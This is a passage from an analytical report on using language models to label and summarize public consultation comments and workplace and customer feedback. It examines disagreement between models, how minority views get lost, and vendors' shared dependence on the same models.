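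In the first part of the experiment, the models had no list of themes. For each comment, a model gave a stance, a main argument in one or two words, and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers worded the instruction in five ways: a minimal version, one with headings and bullet points, one with synonyms, one that told the model it was a senior policy analyst, and one with detailed guidance and examples. Each model ran once with each wording.

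In the second part, the models chose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up for an earlier study of 303 randomly sampled comments from the same docket. Each model ran ten times. Najera and colleagues labelled 150 comments themselves to measure the models' accuracy.

With no list, every model's average stance accuracy was between 93% and 96%, and the wording of the instruction made little difference. The themes varied much more. GPT and Gemini produced about 235 different themes per run on average, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. The models also spread the comments over their themes differently, which the researchers measured with Shannon entropy:

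H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of comments that a model assigned to theme i, and 2^H is the number of equally common themes that would give the same H. That number is about 64 for GPT and Gemini, 39 for Llama and 36 for Mistral. An official who used Mistral would see fewer and larger themes than a colleague who used GPT. With the expert list, the number falls to about five for all four models.

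The researchers then took the theme each model most often gave each comment and sorted the comments by how much the four models agreed.

| Type | What the models did | No list | Expert list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All four gave the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary theme split | They gave two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Deep theme disagreement | They gave three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
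| Stance disagreement | They differed on support or opposition, whatever the themes | 6.3% | 8.7% |

With the expert list, stance accuracy was 91–93%, but Gemini chose the same theme as the researchers for only 70% of comments, GPT for 63%, Llama for 55% and Mistral for 41%. Mistral had the highest stance accuracy in the first part of the experiment, by a few comments in 150, so an agency that chose its model by that score would have picked the one that did worst on themes.

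The models disagreed slightly more about stance when they used the expert list, perhaps because the list ties every theme to a side. Seven categories are for supporters and ten are for opponents, and the instruction was to take the stance from the category. A person who supports the rule but worries about spoilage has to be recorded either as a supporter without that worry or as an opponent. The Mill Road resident would have the same problem.

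### How much of the disagreement is real

The 78.3% figure almost certainly overstates how differently the models interpreted the comments. Najera and colleagues meant to compare groups of similar labels, but near-synonyms still seem to have counted as different themes. In their published example of deep disagreement, all four models marked the comment as opposed, and every label concerned access. The labels varied with the instruction and included "Reduced Access" from Gemini, "Access Loss" from GPT, "Access" from Llama and "Food Access" from Mistral, which most officials would file together.

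The models also had to name a single main argument, a limit that Consult doesn't have. Two models could therefore detect the same points about cost and spoilage but be counted as disagreeing because they chose different ones as the main argument.

The results from the expert list are the better guide because the models all chose from the same labels, and 70% of comments still produced some disagreement. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses deep disagreement without resolving it. They are partly right, since a scheme equivalent to five equally common themes can't preserve many distinctions. But some of the fall from 78.3% to 12.4% must come from merging labels that meant the same thing, which loses no information. The list also has overlapping categories, such as "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food", or "Nutrition" and "Health", so a second expert would probably accept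 some of the choices counted as theme errors.

The percentages also rest on fewer than 1,260 distinct texts, because 475 of the comments were near-copies of nine form letters. The models' handling of those nine letters therefore accounts for more than a third of every figure in the table. The docket was also technical and repetitive. On a more polarized subject, the models' agreement about themes might be higher or lower.

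The most important missing number is how often four people, working separately, would have chosen the same theme. Two policy advisers often disagreed on themes in Consult's early test, and four people would presumably agree less often than two, so human agreement on the SNAP comments might have been no higher than the models' 29.9%. The experiment shows that models differ from one another, but not that they differ more than human analysts do.

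### What a human reader changed after seeing the models' labels

The researchers examined 40 comments more closely, ten from each type of agreement or disagreement. Half were typed into the comment form and half were attached documents. The four models and one human annotator labelled them separately. The researchers then gave each model all four models' labels and let it revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds, each with a supporting quotation, and could keep their own label, adopt one of the models' labels or write a new one.

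This design avoids a weakness of the UK's live tests, because the annotator chose a label before seeing the models' work. The annotator then changed 21 of the 40 labels, 12 to an idea that a model had proposed and 9 to a new one. GPT and Gemini each changed 9 labels, always to another model's idea. Llama and Mistral each changed 17.

The changes people made after seeing the models' labels may not all be due to those labels. People often revise their work on a second reading, and no comparison group reread the comments without seeing the labels. The counts also depend on which labels the researchers treated as the same idea. They merged some groups by hand after the software sorted them, which reduced the number of new ideas attributed to Llama from 20 to 12.

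A convenience-store worker wrote one of the 40 comments. The worker said the shop had been stocking more fresh and healthy food, but also sold hot meals and other goods to customers who don't use SNAP. The worker added that if a rule required a set number of units of each product to be on display at all times, perishable food would spoil.

| Reader | First label | Label after seeing the others |
|---|---|---|
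| GPT | small store burden | unchanged |
| Gemini | Inventory waste | unchanged |
| Llama | Small Business Impact | Practicality Concerns |
| Mistral | small business impact | inventory requirements |
| Annotator | Rules will restrict convenience stores' ability to operate | Unworkable requirements for convenience stores |

None of these labels is wrong, but officials would respond to them differently. "Inventory waste" points to a problem that the department could verify and perhaps fix by setting a lower minimum for fresh produce. "Small business impact" would group the comment with every other complaint about cost, where officials could easily overlook the spoilage. The models also disagreed when they used the expert list, which has separate categories for perishability and costs to businesses. They assigned this comment to at least three different categories.

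In another case, the annotator and the models disagreed about more than emphasis. A dietetic intern in rural Wisconsin wrote about families who depend on small local shops that accept SNAP. Gemini labeled the comment "Improves participant nutrition", and the other three models' labels concerned access or need. The annotator concluded that the rule would make food insecurity worse and kept that label after seeing the models' labels. If the annotator was right, a department using any of the four models could have missed the warning, though a second person might have agreed with the models' labels.

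### What this means for organizations that share a model

Several labels for one comment can be reasonable, so the experiment is more about what institutions notice than about errors. If the Department of Agriculture had used only Mistral, its officials would have seen one arrangement of the comments and would not have known that Gemini would have highlighted waste. If ten agencies all used Mistral, they would all work from its broader themes, and comparing their results would not reveal the alternatives.

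Najera and colleagues compared lists of themes using Jaccard similarity, the number of themes on both lists divided by the number of distinct themes across the two. It averaged 0.13 for one model with different instructions and 0.03 for different models. For two lists of 200 themes each, that means about 46 shared themes with the same model and about 12 with different models. The measure counts only identical labels, so some of the gap may just reflect the words each model tends to use. But the results suggest that if the ten agencies each wrote their own instructions, they would get more similar themes with the same model than with different models, though still far from identical ones. So the earlier arithmetic's case where everyone shares one error completely is probably too extreme for theme generation.

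Four models from four companies gave officials noticeably different pictures of the same comments, even with the same list of themes. This also counts against the view that convergence is unavoidable because all large models interpret text alike. An agency can get a second opinion, at least on themes, by switching models. However, the four models differ in age and ability as well as origin, and newer models could turn out to be more alike.

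The published figures suggest that the models' mistakes overlap more on stance. If the four models had made stance errors independently, at their average rates without a list, they would have disagreed about support or opposition on roughly 22% of comments. They disagreed on 6.3%, so they probably misjudged many of the same comments, or the researchers' labels for those comments were wrong. This check is rough because the error rates come from 150 comments, while the 6.3% covers all 1,260 and uses each model's most frequent answer. Some comments may also be so unclear that any reader would struggle with them. Benchmark studies examine shared mistakes more directly.

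Using different models at different agencies would do little for the convenience-store worker, because a rule usually comes from one agency and has one docket in which to raise spoilage. The worker would benefit only if the Department of Agriculture ran more than one model on the comments it receives.

### Sending disagreements to human readers

Najera and colleagues propose that an agency run several models, keep every label with the name of the model that produced it, and direct its staff to the comments on which the models disagree. The staff would decide how to organize the record, and anyone who wanted to question their decision could still see the alternative labels. The UK Department for Transport's tool instead takes a majority vote and discards the minority answer.

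The researchers don't estimate what the method would cost, but their counts allow an estimate of staff time. Without a list of themes, the method saves almost no reading, because the models disagreed on 1,242 of the 1,260 comments. With the expert list, staff would read 883 comments if they reviewed every disagreement, or 266 if they reviewed only deep theme disagreements and disagreements about stance. If each comment takes three minutes, reading the whole docket would take 63 hours, every disagreement 44 hours and the narrower group about 13 hours. Running three extra models would probably cost little by comparison, judging by what Consult cost to run.

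At the same rate, the narrower group would be about 63,000 of the 300,000 comments on EPA's greenhouse gas proposal and would take one person roughly a year and a half. Removing duplicates first would shrink the job, perhaps by a lot, since staff need to read a form letter only once. In the SNAP docket, it would have cut the 1,260 comments to fewer than 800 distinct texts. The agency would also need people who know the subject to write a good list of themes before it started. Where staff already read every comment, as HHS says they do for one of its tools, the method would add little reading and could help them see which comments deserve more time.

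It is less clear that disagreement picks out the right comments. The experiment didn't test whether the comments that divided the models contained more important points than the rest, or more points that officials would otherwise have missed. Some comments will have divided the models only because they fit two overlapping categories.

The method is weakest where all the models make the same mistake, because comments on which they agree go unread. With the expert list, there would have been 377 of these. If all four models filed the Mill Road resident's comment under "unreliable buses" and dropped the sentence about the carer, the audit would record agreement. Reading a random sample of the comments on which the models agree would help to catch such errors. Reading 50 of the 377 would take two and a half hours at the same rate, and if an error affected one in twenty of the 377, the sample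 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one example.

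## Which views are lost when a model summarizes many people

Decision-makers may never look at the labels on individual comments and are more likely to read a short summary. If the Mill Road consultation produces thirty themes and the summary for councillors has room for five, it leaves out the other twenty-five even if the model labelled every comment correctly. If many institutions use tools that leave out similar themes, those institutions will tend to overlook the same views.

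### How a habit becomes a common blind spot

Suppose twenty councils each receive comments about the same fourteen concerns, and each council's summary has room for five. Four concerns are so common that every summary includes them, which leaves one place for the other ten. If each council's analysts fill that place independently and at random, each of the ten appears in two summaries on average and has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). If all twenty councils use a model that always picks the same concern, that concern appears in all twenty summaries and the other nine appear in none.

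Models do seem to have habits of this kind. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 13 models summarized 581 documents (medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts) in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The researchers checked which questions about a document each summary could still answer. A model has to drop more as the limit tightens, so what it keeps longest indicates what it treats as important.

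Each model kept much the same content when it summarized a document again. Agreement between its runs was about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same family did not consistently agree with each other more than with other companies' models, which suggests that the tendency to keep certain content is partly shared across the industry. How often a topic appeared did not fully explain whether the models kept it. Only 26% of the medical abstracts mentioned side effects, but summaries of those that did regularly included them.

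Eighteen experts rated how important each question was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with what the models kept, barely above the 0.22 for a baseline that selected content at random. The experts didn't agree well among themselves either, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.60 depending on the type of document. The models' own ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what their summaries kept, so an official probably can't find out what a model tends to keep by asking it what matters. These were technical texts, though, and the models summarized one document at a time, so they may select content differently when summarizing thousands of short opinions.

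*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the classic account of why an administration's categories matter. Scott argued that states make society "legible" by replacing local arrangements with standard ones, such as surnames, censuses and uniform measures. In one of his examples, German scientific forestry, officials recorded forests as quantities of saleable timber and left out the fodder and medicinal plants villagers gathered there. They then replanted the forests in rows of a single species to suit their tables. Timber yields rose at first, but later plantings did badly.

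A list of themes works like the headings of those tables. An official who plans by the totals has no reason to look for a concern that has no heading, such as the carer's parking. Councils that draw up their own headings will probably miss different concerns, but a shared tool can make them all miss the same ones. Scott did not oppose all simplification, though, and the disasters he describes also required a state powerful enough to impose its plan and a public too weak to resist. A council is in a different position because residents can complain to councillors and their original comments stay on file.

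### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries reflect individual opinions. Researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, and 300 Americans answered each one. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary reflected it. The researchers published the opinions and ratings as a dataset called DeliberationBank and used the ratings to train a small "judge" model. The judge then scored summaries by 18 language models against the individual opinions those models had summarized.

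The researchers defined minorities in two ways. For two of the questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. They also used software to pick out the tenth or so of opinions with the most unusual content. By both definitions, minority opinions generally scored lower than the rest.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Question | Gap in representativeness (0–1 scale) |
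|---|---|---|
| People who said their view differed from most | Tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| People who said their view differed from most | How AI has changed your life | about 0.02 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | How AI has changed your life | 0.04 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | All ten questions | 0.036 |
| Opinions chosen at random, as a check | All ten questions | 0.001 |

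A gap of 0.036 is small. It equals about 0.3 points on the raters' five-point scale, because the researchers converted each point to 0.125. The gap was also consistent across the models, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

These figures don't show how often summaries left out a minority opinion entirely. If an opinion scored 4 when the summary covered it and 2 when it didn't, a gap of 0.3 points would mean that summaries left out minority opinions 15 percentage points more often than other opinions. The same gap could arise if summaries covered every minority opinion a little less fully.

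The scores are approximate, since the judge's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. Its training data came from people whose own comments were not among those summarized, so their ratings reflect whether they recognized their view in the summary, not whether the model had omitted a comment they submitted. The judge might also underrate a summary's coverage of unusual opinions, because its training data included few like them.

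Some omissions were reasonable too. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and few policymakers need to know that. But one person who considered themselves in the minority was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data. The researchers suggest that models overlook such opinions because people express them with less confidence or clarity. That could affect people like the Mill Road resident, who was supportive but worried.

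There was little overlap between the people who felt they were in a minority and the people whose opinions the software classified as unusual. Fewer than 10% of all the opinions in the two groups combined were in both. A company that improved its tool for one group might therefore not help the other.

### Customer reviews

Researchers can define a minority in customer reviews by sentiment. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 300 sets of eight Amazon reviews and asked for a 50-word summary of each set. A separate model estimated whether each review supported each sentence of the summary. All 13 models over-represented negative reviews more than neutral or positive ones, and almost all also favoured the most common sentiment in the set.

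Li and colleagues report the second result separately for six models. When most reviews in a set were negative, a positive review was 3 to 8 percentage points less likely than the average review to support a given sentence of the summary. When most were positive, a negative review was between 5 points less likely and 2 points more likely to do so. Positive reviews therefore lost more coverage when they were in the minority than negative reviews did.

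Amazon produces its own review summaries in three steps, according to *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026). Older machine-learning software first extracts the keywords that reviews mention most. Amazon then measures sentiment only in reviews that contain those keywords, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that contains none of these keywords has no effect on the summary, and replacing the language model wouldn't change that, because the software has already discarded the review. Zhai and Ching find that fake reviews benefit from this process because they resemble one another and tend to praise the same general merits.

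Rare complaints don't always disappear from AI summaries. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) describes a product for which only four reviews, fewer than 1% of its ratings, could be read as criticizing ease of use. That criticism took up about a third of the AI summary. In contrast, *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries made hotel reviews sound more positive, most of all for bad hotels.

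Whether a tool understates or exaggerates complaints seems to depend on the steps around the model as well as on the model itself, so neither error can be assumed of every tool. Organizations that rent the same product get the same steps, whatever instructions they give their own staff.

### Whether different models lose the same views

The 18 models had similar gaps in DeliberationBank, but they may not have neglected the same opinions. The researchers didn't test for this, although the judge's scores for individual opinions seem to make such a test possible.

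Li and colleagues provide some evidence about which broad categories of views are lost. In their tests on tweets, all 13 models over-represented left-leaning authors and supporters of whatever was under discussion. In news articles about disputed claims, all 13 over-represented the side opposing the claim. The political tilt in tweets was tiny, with the models scoring between 0.003 and 0.007 on a measure where randomly chosen sentences scored 0.003. A single model did the measuring for these results, so any bias it had would look like a bias that the 13 shared. But Li and colleagues found mostly similar patterns when they repeated the calculations with other measuring models.

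Models differ more in how they handle open disagreement. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had models summarize film critics' reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing. GPT-5 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models could represent these disagreements reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same method.

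The researchers got steadier results by separating the decision about what to report from the writing. Their software records each critic's verdict on seven aspects of a film. A formula then finds the description of the film that disagrees least with the critics overall, and the language model only puts that description into words. With this method, weaker models did nearly as well as stronger ones. The formula can still leave out minority views, because if eight of ten critics like the pacing, "good pacing" conflicts with only two of them. But an official can read and change the formula, which is much harder to do with a tendency built into a model.

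On the SNAP comments, the four models often chose different themes even from the same list. Overall, the evidence suggests that models all slightly favour common, clearly worded views but differ in which particular points they keep. If so, a second model would recover some of what the first one lost, but much the same people would still tend to lose out.

### What people leave out, and what instructions can fix

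Human summaries lose minority views as well. Analysts who draw their themes from a sample will miss many rare points. It was presumably people at the Independent Water Commission who decided to list only the top five themes for one question. Aghaebe and colleagues cite research showing that older summarizing software also favoured majorities. DeliberationBank contains no human-written summaries, so it can't show that models represent minority views worse than a human analyst would.

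People may even prefer the machine's version. *Agora* (2026) cites an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which participants often preferred AI-written statements of common ground to those of human mediators, partly because they seemed clearer and more impartial. People also have limited time. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) estimate that each successful use of Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's comments, takes dozens of hours of human analysis.

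Telling a model to be fair has done little so far. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested five models on sets of political tweets and product reviews with a known balance of opinion. In one set of results, between 55% and 58% of ordinary summaries failed a test of whether they represented opinions in fair proportions. Adding "be fair with your output" changed that rate by at most about two percentage points, and raised it for one model. Telling the models to first count the opinions on each side raised the failure rate for four of the five. Giving both instructions lowered it for all five compared with asking for fairness alone, but only by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, so current models may follow such instructions better.

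A summary that represented views in proportion would still leave out rare ones. If 1% of residents mention carers' parking, that topic's share of a five-point list is a twentieth of a point. A separate instruction to look for rare points, like the transport department's search for "golden insights", is better suited to finding them. Adding that instruction to a shared tool could help every organization that uses it, whereas twenty separate teams would each have to think of it.

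### Who decides which themes exist

In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Leam (2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four ways of analysing the same 63 United Nations documents on AI from 2017 to 2024. A "code" here is a short label for a passage, and analysts group codes into themes.

| Method | What it produced | What the researchers noted |
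|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The standard for depth | Caught implied relationships and unstated assumptions |
| Statistical topic model | 14 rough topics | Very cheap, but gave no supporting quotations |
| Custom version of GPT-4, with analysts developing the themes | 713 codes and 12 themes | Best balance of depth and scope, but needed checking throughout |
| Script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, later cut to 9 | Ran without manual control, but people had to set the rules for merging |

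All four methods covered the same core areas, including human rights, security and international cooperation. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among them. The methods trade off speed, cost, depth and oversight, and the researchers argue that the institution has to decide which it values most.

The scripted method is the most relevant to shared tools. It analysed each document separately, so the researchers had to write rules for combining 57 themes into nine. As they put it, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". A vendor selling a finished product may give all its customers the same rules, so their findings could converge even if the vendor used a different model for each customer. The UN documents are official prose, and the methods might differ more on informal comments from thousands of people.

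Turobov and Coyle want each institution to write down its procedure and have a senior official approve it. Their protocol, which developed from *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024), requires a quotation for every code so a reader can check it against the source.

### Proposed standards for listening with AI

Beth Simone Noveck, who develops courses on public engagement for civil servants, sets out broader standards in *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy. She accepts that governments already collect more input than they can process and that AI can help. But she wants institutions to be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace a summary back to the evidence, let the people it represents challenge it, and connect what they hear to decisions.

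Traceability is the easiest of these to build. *First Impressions* (2026) suggests linking each claim in a review summary to the reviews that support it. A tool called VoicesView does something similar for comments at US council meetings. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle tried it. The share who felt local government hears their own voice rose from 28% to 46%. However, they were no more likely to believe public comment influences council decisions, so traceability alone doesn't provide the connection to decisions that Noveck asks for.

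A more basic limit is that links from claims to comments can't show a comment that led to no claim. The Mill Road resident would need a link from her comment to wherever the council recorded it. If she found it only under "unreliable buses", she could object. But only people with the time and confidence to check could contest the summary this way.

Small and colleagues suggest that participants could evaluate AI-written text during the consultation, as they already vote on one another's comments. This would catch some errors before officials see the result. But a simple majority vote would protect minorities poorly, because most voters wouldn't notice that someone else's point was missing. A council could instead ask each participant whether the summary includes their main point and publish the answers by group.

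### What would show that institutions have converged

None of these experiments compares what organizations noticed before and after they adopted a common model, so they make convergence plausible but don't show that it has happened. A direct test would need the themes that many organizations reported in both periods. It would also need similar organizations that kept their old methods, because a recession or an election can make everyone notice the same things at once.

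Researchers would also have to check the original comments to see what each report left out. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) describes a suitable measure, in which software extracts the distinct opinions from a set of reviews and people judge whether the summary mentions each one. Applying this measure to each organization's comments would show what share of the opinions the software found were missing from its report, and whether the same kinds were missing from all the reports.

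The UK government could run such a test. Consult's wider rollout is not due until 2027, so departments still have time to record what their current methods find.

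## Employee and customer feedback platforms and the models beneath them

Consult is still in testing, but employers and retailers can already subscribe to finished products that do much the same job. Each vendor sells one product to many organizations, so these platforms are a good place to look for shared dependence on the same models. Documentation for six well-known platforms suggests that they overlap most in the models that write summaries. Several vendors still use models they built themselves to label topics and sentiment.

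### What the vendors disclose

The main evidence comes from product documentation and lists of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data on a vendor's behalf. Qualtrics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Administration* is the most detailed. It names a model for almost every generative feature of the company's platform, which covers both staff surveys and customer feedback. Microsoft names the model behind Copilot in Viva Glint, its employee survey product. Two other employee survey vendors disclose less. Culture Amp's *AI Compliance FAQ* (2026) gives Gemini and Claude as examples of the models the company uses, while Perceptyx (2026) names its suppliers but not their models.

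Workday's *Concept* (2025) documents the AI summaries in the company's Peakon employee survey but names no model. Medallia, whose platform mainly collects customer feedback, also names no model in *Personal data, security, and privacy for genAI features*.

| Platform | Date of document | What writes the summaries | What labels topics or sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viva Glint | Undated | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Glint's existing topic model |
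| Qualtrics, staff surveys | Undated | GPT-4o with Qualtrics' own models | Qualtrics' own model (sentiment) |
| Qualtrics, customer feedback | Undated | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two of Qualtrics' own models (topics); own model (sentiment) |
| Culture Amp | January 2026 | Gemini and Claude given as examples, not matched to features | Not disclosed |
| Perceptyx | June 2026 | OpenAI and Google models, versions not disclosed | Perceptyx's own models |
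| Workday Peakon | September 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Medallia | Undated | Not disclosed | Medallia's own model (sentiment) |

Microsoft describes GPT-4 as OpenAI's latest model, so its entry is probably out of date.

The overlap is clearest for OpenAI's models. Qualtrics and Viva Glint both use GPT-4-generation models to summarize staff comments. Qualtrics uses GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud, as Consult did in May 2025. If a civil servant's department used Qualtrics, the same model could therefore process both her consultation response and her staff survey answers.

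Anthropic's Claude models appear more often on customer feedback platforms. Qualtrics uses a Claude model to generate topics from customer feedback. Alida, a customer research platform, uses Claude to label topics and sentiment and to group open-ended answers. It is retiring the English-only model it built in 2019. Gallup also uses versions of Claude in its workplace survey platform, though it doesn't specify whether it uses them to write comment summaries.

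Vendors that build their own models reduce this convergence. Medallia's CoreText system turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with the same meaning get the same numbers in any language. Other models use those numbers to predict, for example, whether a phrase is positive or makes a suggestion. Perceptyx uses its own models to label themes, sentiment and emotion, and its customers have to opt in to the features that run on OpenAI's or Google's models. A flaw in GPT-4o therefore needn't affect the labels on either platform. But a vendor's customers all share its models, so twenty employers that use Perceptyx could still get the same errors.

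Tracing a platform to its model may be getting harder. In January, Perceptyx (2026) still named GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 as the models behind its optional features, but by June it named only the companies. Subprocessor lists often don't identify the model, because they exist to tell customers who handles their data. Culture Amp's *Subprocessor list* identifies Anthropic as a supplier of language models but Google only as a supplier of email, analytics and translation. Medallia lists Amazon's cloud as a host for its language models, but that cloud offers models from many companies. In May, Workday (2026) announced that Google's Gemini would be the default model for Sana, another of its products, but this doesn't show which model Peakon uses.

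Platforms also differ in how much control they give organizations over AI features. Qualtrics keeps generative features off until an administrator enables them, whereas Microsoft turns Copilot in Viva Glint on by default. Culture Amp lets employers disable comment summaries but not its topic and sentiment labels, which it considers essential to its reports.

### When a vendor changes the model

A vendor can change the model for all its customers at once. According to Qualtrics' *Trust Center*, the feature that generates topics from customer feedback used OpenAI's o1 in US data centres and GPT-4 elsewhere. Qualtrics then switched the feature to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models of its own. Before the switch, a company's topics could depend on which data centre stored its feedback.

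Companies use topics like these to track complaints over time. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a product team that wants to know whether its spending on a faster system has reduced the share of comments about slow response times. If a new model classifies some of those comments under "reliability", the share could fall without the system getting any faster. Many of the vendor's customers might see a similar fall in the same month and mistake it for an industry trend. A company that kept its existing list of topics would be less exposed to this error, since the Qualtrics feature is for creating the list.

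### An ironic employee and a Scottish customer

Suppose a staff survey asks a warehouse worker to score her working hours. She gives them 3 out of 10 and writes, "Great new app for the rota! Now I can find out on Friday that I work Saturday."

She means that a day's notice is too short. The software could assign her comment the topic "scheduling" or "workplace technology", and the second would send her complaint to whoever looks after the app. The software also scores the comment's sentiment, and it would count her complaint as praise if it took "great" literally.

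Platforms then summarize the comments, but they differ in whether they use survey scores, which can help identify irony. Peakon divides comments into those with scores of 0–6, 7–8 and 9–10 and summarizes each group separately, using the group as one of its inputs. The worker's score of 3 is then a strong hint that she isn't really pleased. Copilot in Viva Glint doesn't use survey scores, so it would have to detect the joke from the comment and any sentiment label attached to it.

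Some platforms also advise the manager on what to do. Qualtrics has a feature that suggests actions based on a team's scores, comments and profile information. If it misread the comment, it might suggest building on the app's popularity, while a correct reading might lead it to suggest publishing the rota earlier. The low score could help it avoid that mistake. The feature and the comment summaries both use GPT-4o, so a manager who sees the same misreading in both shouldn't treat one as confirmation of the other.

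Suppose a shoe retailer receives this complaint: "Yous sent us the wrong size twice. The lassie on the phone was dead nice, but I cannae be bothered wi it noo." In Scots, "us" can mean "me" and "dead nice" means "very nice". The customer liked the person on the phone but has given up on getting the shoes.

Medallia scores the sentiment of individual phrases, so its software could record the wrong size as negative and the phone call as positive. A tool that gives the whole complaint one label might choose "neutral" or "mixed". Either approach could miss that the customer has given up, which may be what the retailer most needs to know. On Qualtrics, the retailer could also use GPT-4o to answer a manager's questions about the feedback, or to draft a reply to the customer if she had posted her complaint as an online review.

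Current large models would probably interpret both comments correctly most of the time, but platforms often use older or smaller ones. Qualtrics labels recorded customer calls with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. If the Scottish customer had complained by phone, speech recognition software would also have had to transcribe "cannae" correctly before the model processed it.

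### How well the software reads comments

The vendors publish little about accuracy. Perceptyx lists the measures it uses to test its models, including F1, but gives no scores. Microsoft's answer to a question about Copilot's performance metrics describes its testing without giving figures.

Dimension Labs, which runs a platform for analysing customer text, has more detailed results. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 to label 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. The model classified the customer's tone as positive, neutral or negative and, under a separate instruction, estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations themselves, giving 355 of them a 3 or lower.

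| Measured against customers' own ratings | Tone | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the rating | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Share of low ratings that the label caught | 30% | 31% |
| Share of the label's warnings that were correct | 29% | 51% |

Estimating satisfaction produced far fewer false alarms but still missed more than two-thirds of the unhappy customers. Its overall accuracy was 91%, but marking every customer as satisfied would have been just as accurate, because so few ratings were low.

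One customer wrote politely about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent and then gave the lowest rating, calling the process "too convoluted". A model that labels such a conversation neutral may be right about the tone, but the company wanted to know whether the customer got help. Companies that all relied on tone would tend to overlook polite, unhappy customers even if each used a different model.

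*Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) gives some evidence on shared errors. The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o sort users' comments by the product quality they concerned, such as security or user-friendliness. They ran each model with two types of prompt, each with and without examples, which made eight set-ups. A majority vote among the eight found only 45% of the comments about user-friendliness and 47% of those about security, although 82% of the comments it placed in each category belonged there.

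When all eight set-ups agreed, they were right 85.5% of the time, so about one unanimous answer in seven was wrong. If each set-up had got 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong independently, only about one unanimous answer in 900 would have been wrong (0.3⁸ compared with 0.7⁸). The comparison is rough, because some comments are harder than others and some human labels may be questionable. But the result suggests that a company can't rule out a mistake by rewording its prompt or switching between two OpenAI models.

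There is less evidence about employees' comments. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) used more than 13,000 answers from full-time workers who were asked for one thing they wanted senior leaders to know. Language models grouped the answers into themes, and the researchers examined whether the name, description and quotations for each theme matched in 70 summaries. This is useful for checking the themes a model reports, but not what it leaves out. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) reports that there is little research on using language models to code open survey answers, and cites an earlier test in which accuracy varied even among models of the same family.

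### Dialects, second languages and shared translators

None of these accuracy figures is broken down by dialect or first language, so they don't show whether the Scottish customer would fare worse than one who wrote standard English. The risk is plausible, since researchers have documented dialect bias in Perspective API, a comment classifier that many publishers share. But the UK Department for Transport found no consistent difference by first language in its small test.

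Some mistakes would be hard to notice. An engineer from India who writes "I have some doubts about the new rota" may only mean that she has questions, because "doubt" often means "question" in Indian English. A tool might count her as a critic of the rota, and because her comment is already in English, there is no translation to check.

For comments in other languages, platforms may depend on the same translation service, which the table above doesn't show. *AI in Workday Peakon*, by the consultancy Vivicta, reports that Peakon sends comments to Google's translation service. Culture Amp also uses Google for translation, and Medallia offers it as an option, while Gallup uses Amazon's service to translate comments into US English. So Peakon, Culture Amp and Medallia might use three different models for their summaries and still depend on the same translator. If the warehouse worker had made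 her joke in Polish and the translation lost the irony, using a different model to summarize the English version would not restore it.

Leaving translation off can be worse, because Peakon's summaries then cover only comments in English. Copilot in Viva Glint supports more than 60 languages, but Microsoft acknowledges that it can't detect potential biases between comments in different languages. An employer could test for this by translating a sample of comments into several languages and checking whether their labels change.

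### The case for using these tools

Without an inaccurate tool, often nobody would read the comments at all. In Potteiger's data, customers rated fewer than 6% of the conversations and left a written remark on about 2%. If the unrated conversations were like the rated ones, about 6,400 of the 70,450 conversations would have involved an unhappy customer. The satisfaction estimate would flag about 3,900 conversations, some 2,000 of them correctly. A company that looked only at ratings would have known of 355 of the unhappy ones. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, so the true numbers could be quite different, but the tool would probably still find many unhappy customers the company would otherwise have overlooked.

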